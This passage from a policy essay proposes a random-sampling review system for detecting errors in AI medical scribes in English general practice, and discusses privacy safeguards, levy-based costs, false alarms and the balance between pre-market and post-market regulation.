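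Both systems depend on outcomes that appear in ordinary records, such as bleeding and repeat operations. AI scribe errors, such as an omitted allergy, have no code, so an equivalent system for scribes would have to create its own data. It would need a common rubric for serious errors, version identifiers from vendors, a random sample of transcripts or recordings, and a body to pool the results.

In the Midlands purchase, for example, which covers 1,239 general practices, the pooling body could choose four visits at random from each practice every month. The practice would keep those transcripts until a trained reviewer had compared them with the signed notes. The reviewer would apply the rubric and report the error count, the type of visit and the scribe's version. The resulting 4,956 notes a month would be enough to detect a rise in serious errors from 2 to 3 per cent between one month and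 the next. Reviewing would take 20 minutes per practice each month, or an hour if the reviewer listened to 15-minute recordings.

Four notes a month are too few to reveal a fault in one practice, so local checks would have to continue. Reviewers would also have to score the same few notes each month to keep their scoring consistent.

To act on the results, the body that pools them would need authority to ask the vendor for its release dates and logs, and either the buyer or the regulator would need the power to stop a new version. An independent institute or a regulator could run this body more credibly than a company that sells AI scribes or the managers who bought one.

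### Privacy, cost and delay

Patients may reasonably object to strangers reading their consultations. In the British call for evidence, 82 per cent of patients and members of the public considered the present rules on data governance and privacy insufficient, and respondents warned that surveillance should not give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential data. Sentinel's design would address much of this concern, because the transcripts would stay with the practice and only counts would leave it. The pooling body would still have to merge very small groups, since a single visit in a rare language could identify the patient. When reviewers found a fault, the vendor would need to see some examples to repair it, and names and other identifying details in them would be replaced.

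Cost is the main objection for small companies. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's approach to AI, including the growing burden of surveillance, favours vendors that are already equipped for regulation and speeds up consolidation among device makers. Sharing the cost through a levy on each note would reduce this effect. At the rates assumed earlier, checking 3,820 notes a quarter costs about $32,000 per product, or $864,000 for the 27 scribes in use in England. If these products together produced 30 million notes a quarter, a levy of about three cents a note would cover it. A start-up with 15,000 notes would pay roughly $430 instead of $32,000. Large vendors would no doubt object to paying for checks on their small competitors.

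If the body tested 27 scribes every month at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would get about 16 false alarms a year even if no scribe's performance changed, and about half would suggest a decline. Withdrawing a scribe each time would needlessly take a useful tool from thousands of clinicians. The body should first respond to an alarm by taking a second sample, and pause only the new version if the old one is still available.

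Opinions differ on whether more regulation would slow adoption too much. In the call for evidence, 65 per cent of industry respondents called the present framework restrictive, while 77 per cent of patients and members of the public called it too loose or somewhat loose. Monitoring after sale could in principle satisfy both groups, because a product can reach patients sooner if someone is watching it closely. The Commission's report proposes such a shift, which *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) describes as "a rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase".

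Allowing earlier access in exchange for later monitoring is bad for patients if the monitoring does not follow. In the United States, active surveillance of devices began 12 years after Congress asked for it. A regulator that plans to require less evidence before sale should therefore have the reviewers, rubric and version records working first.
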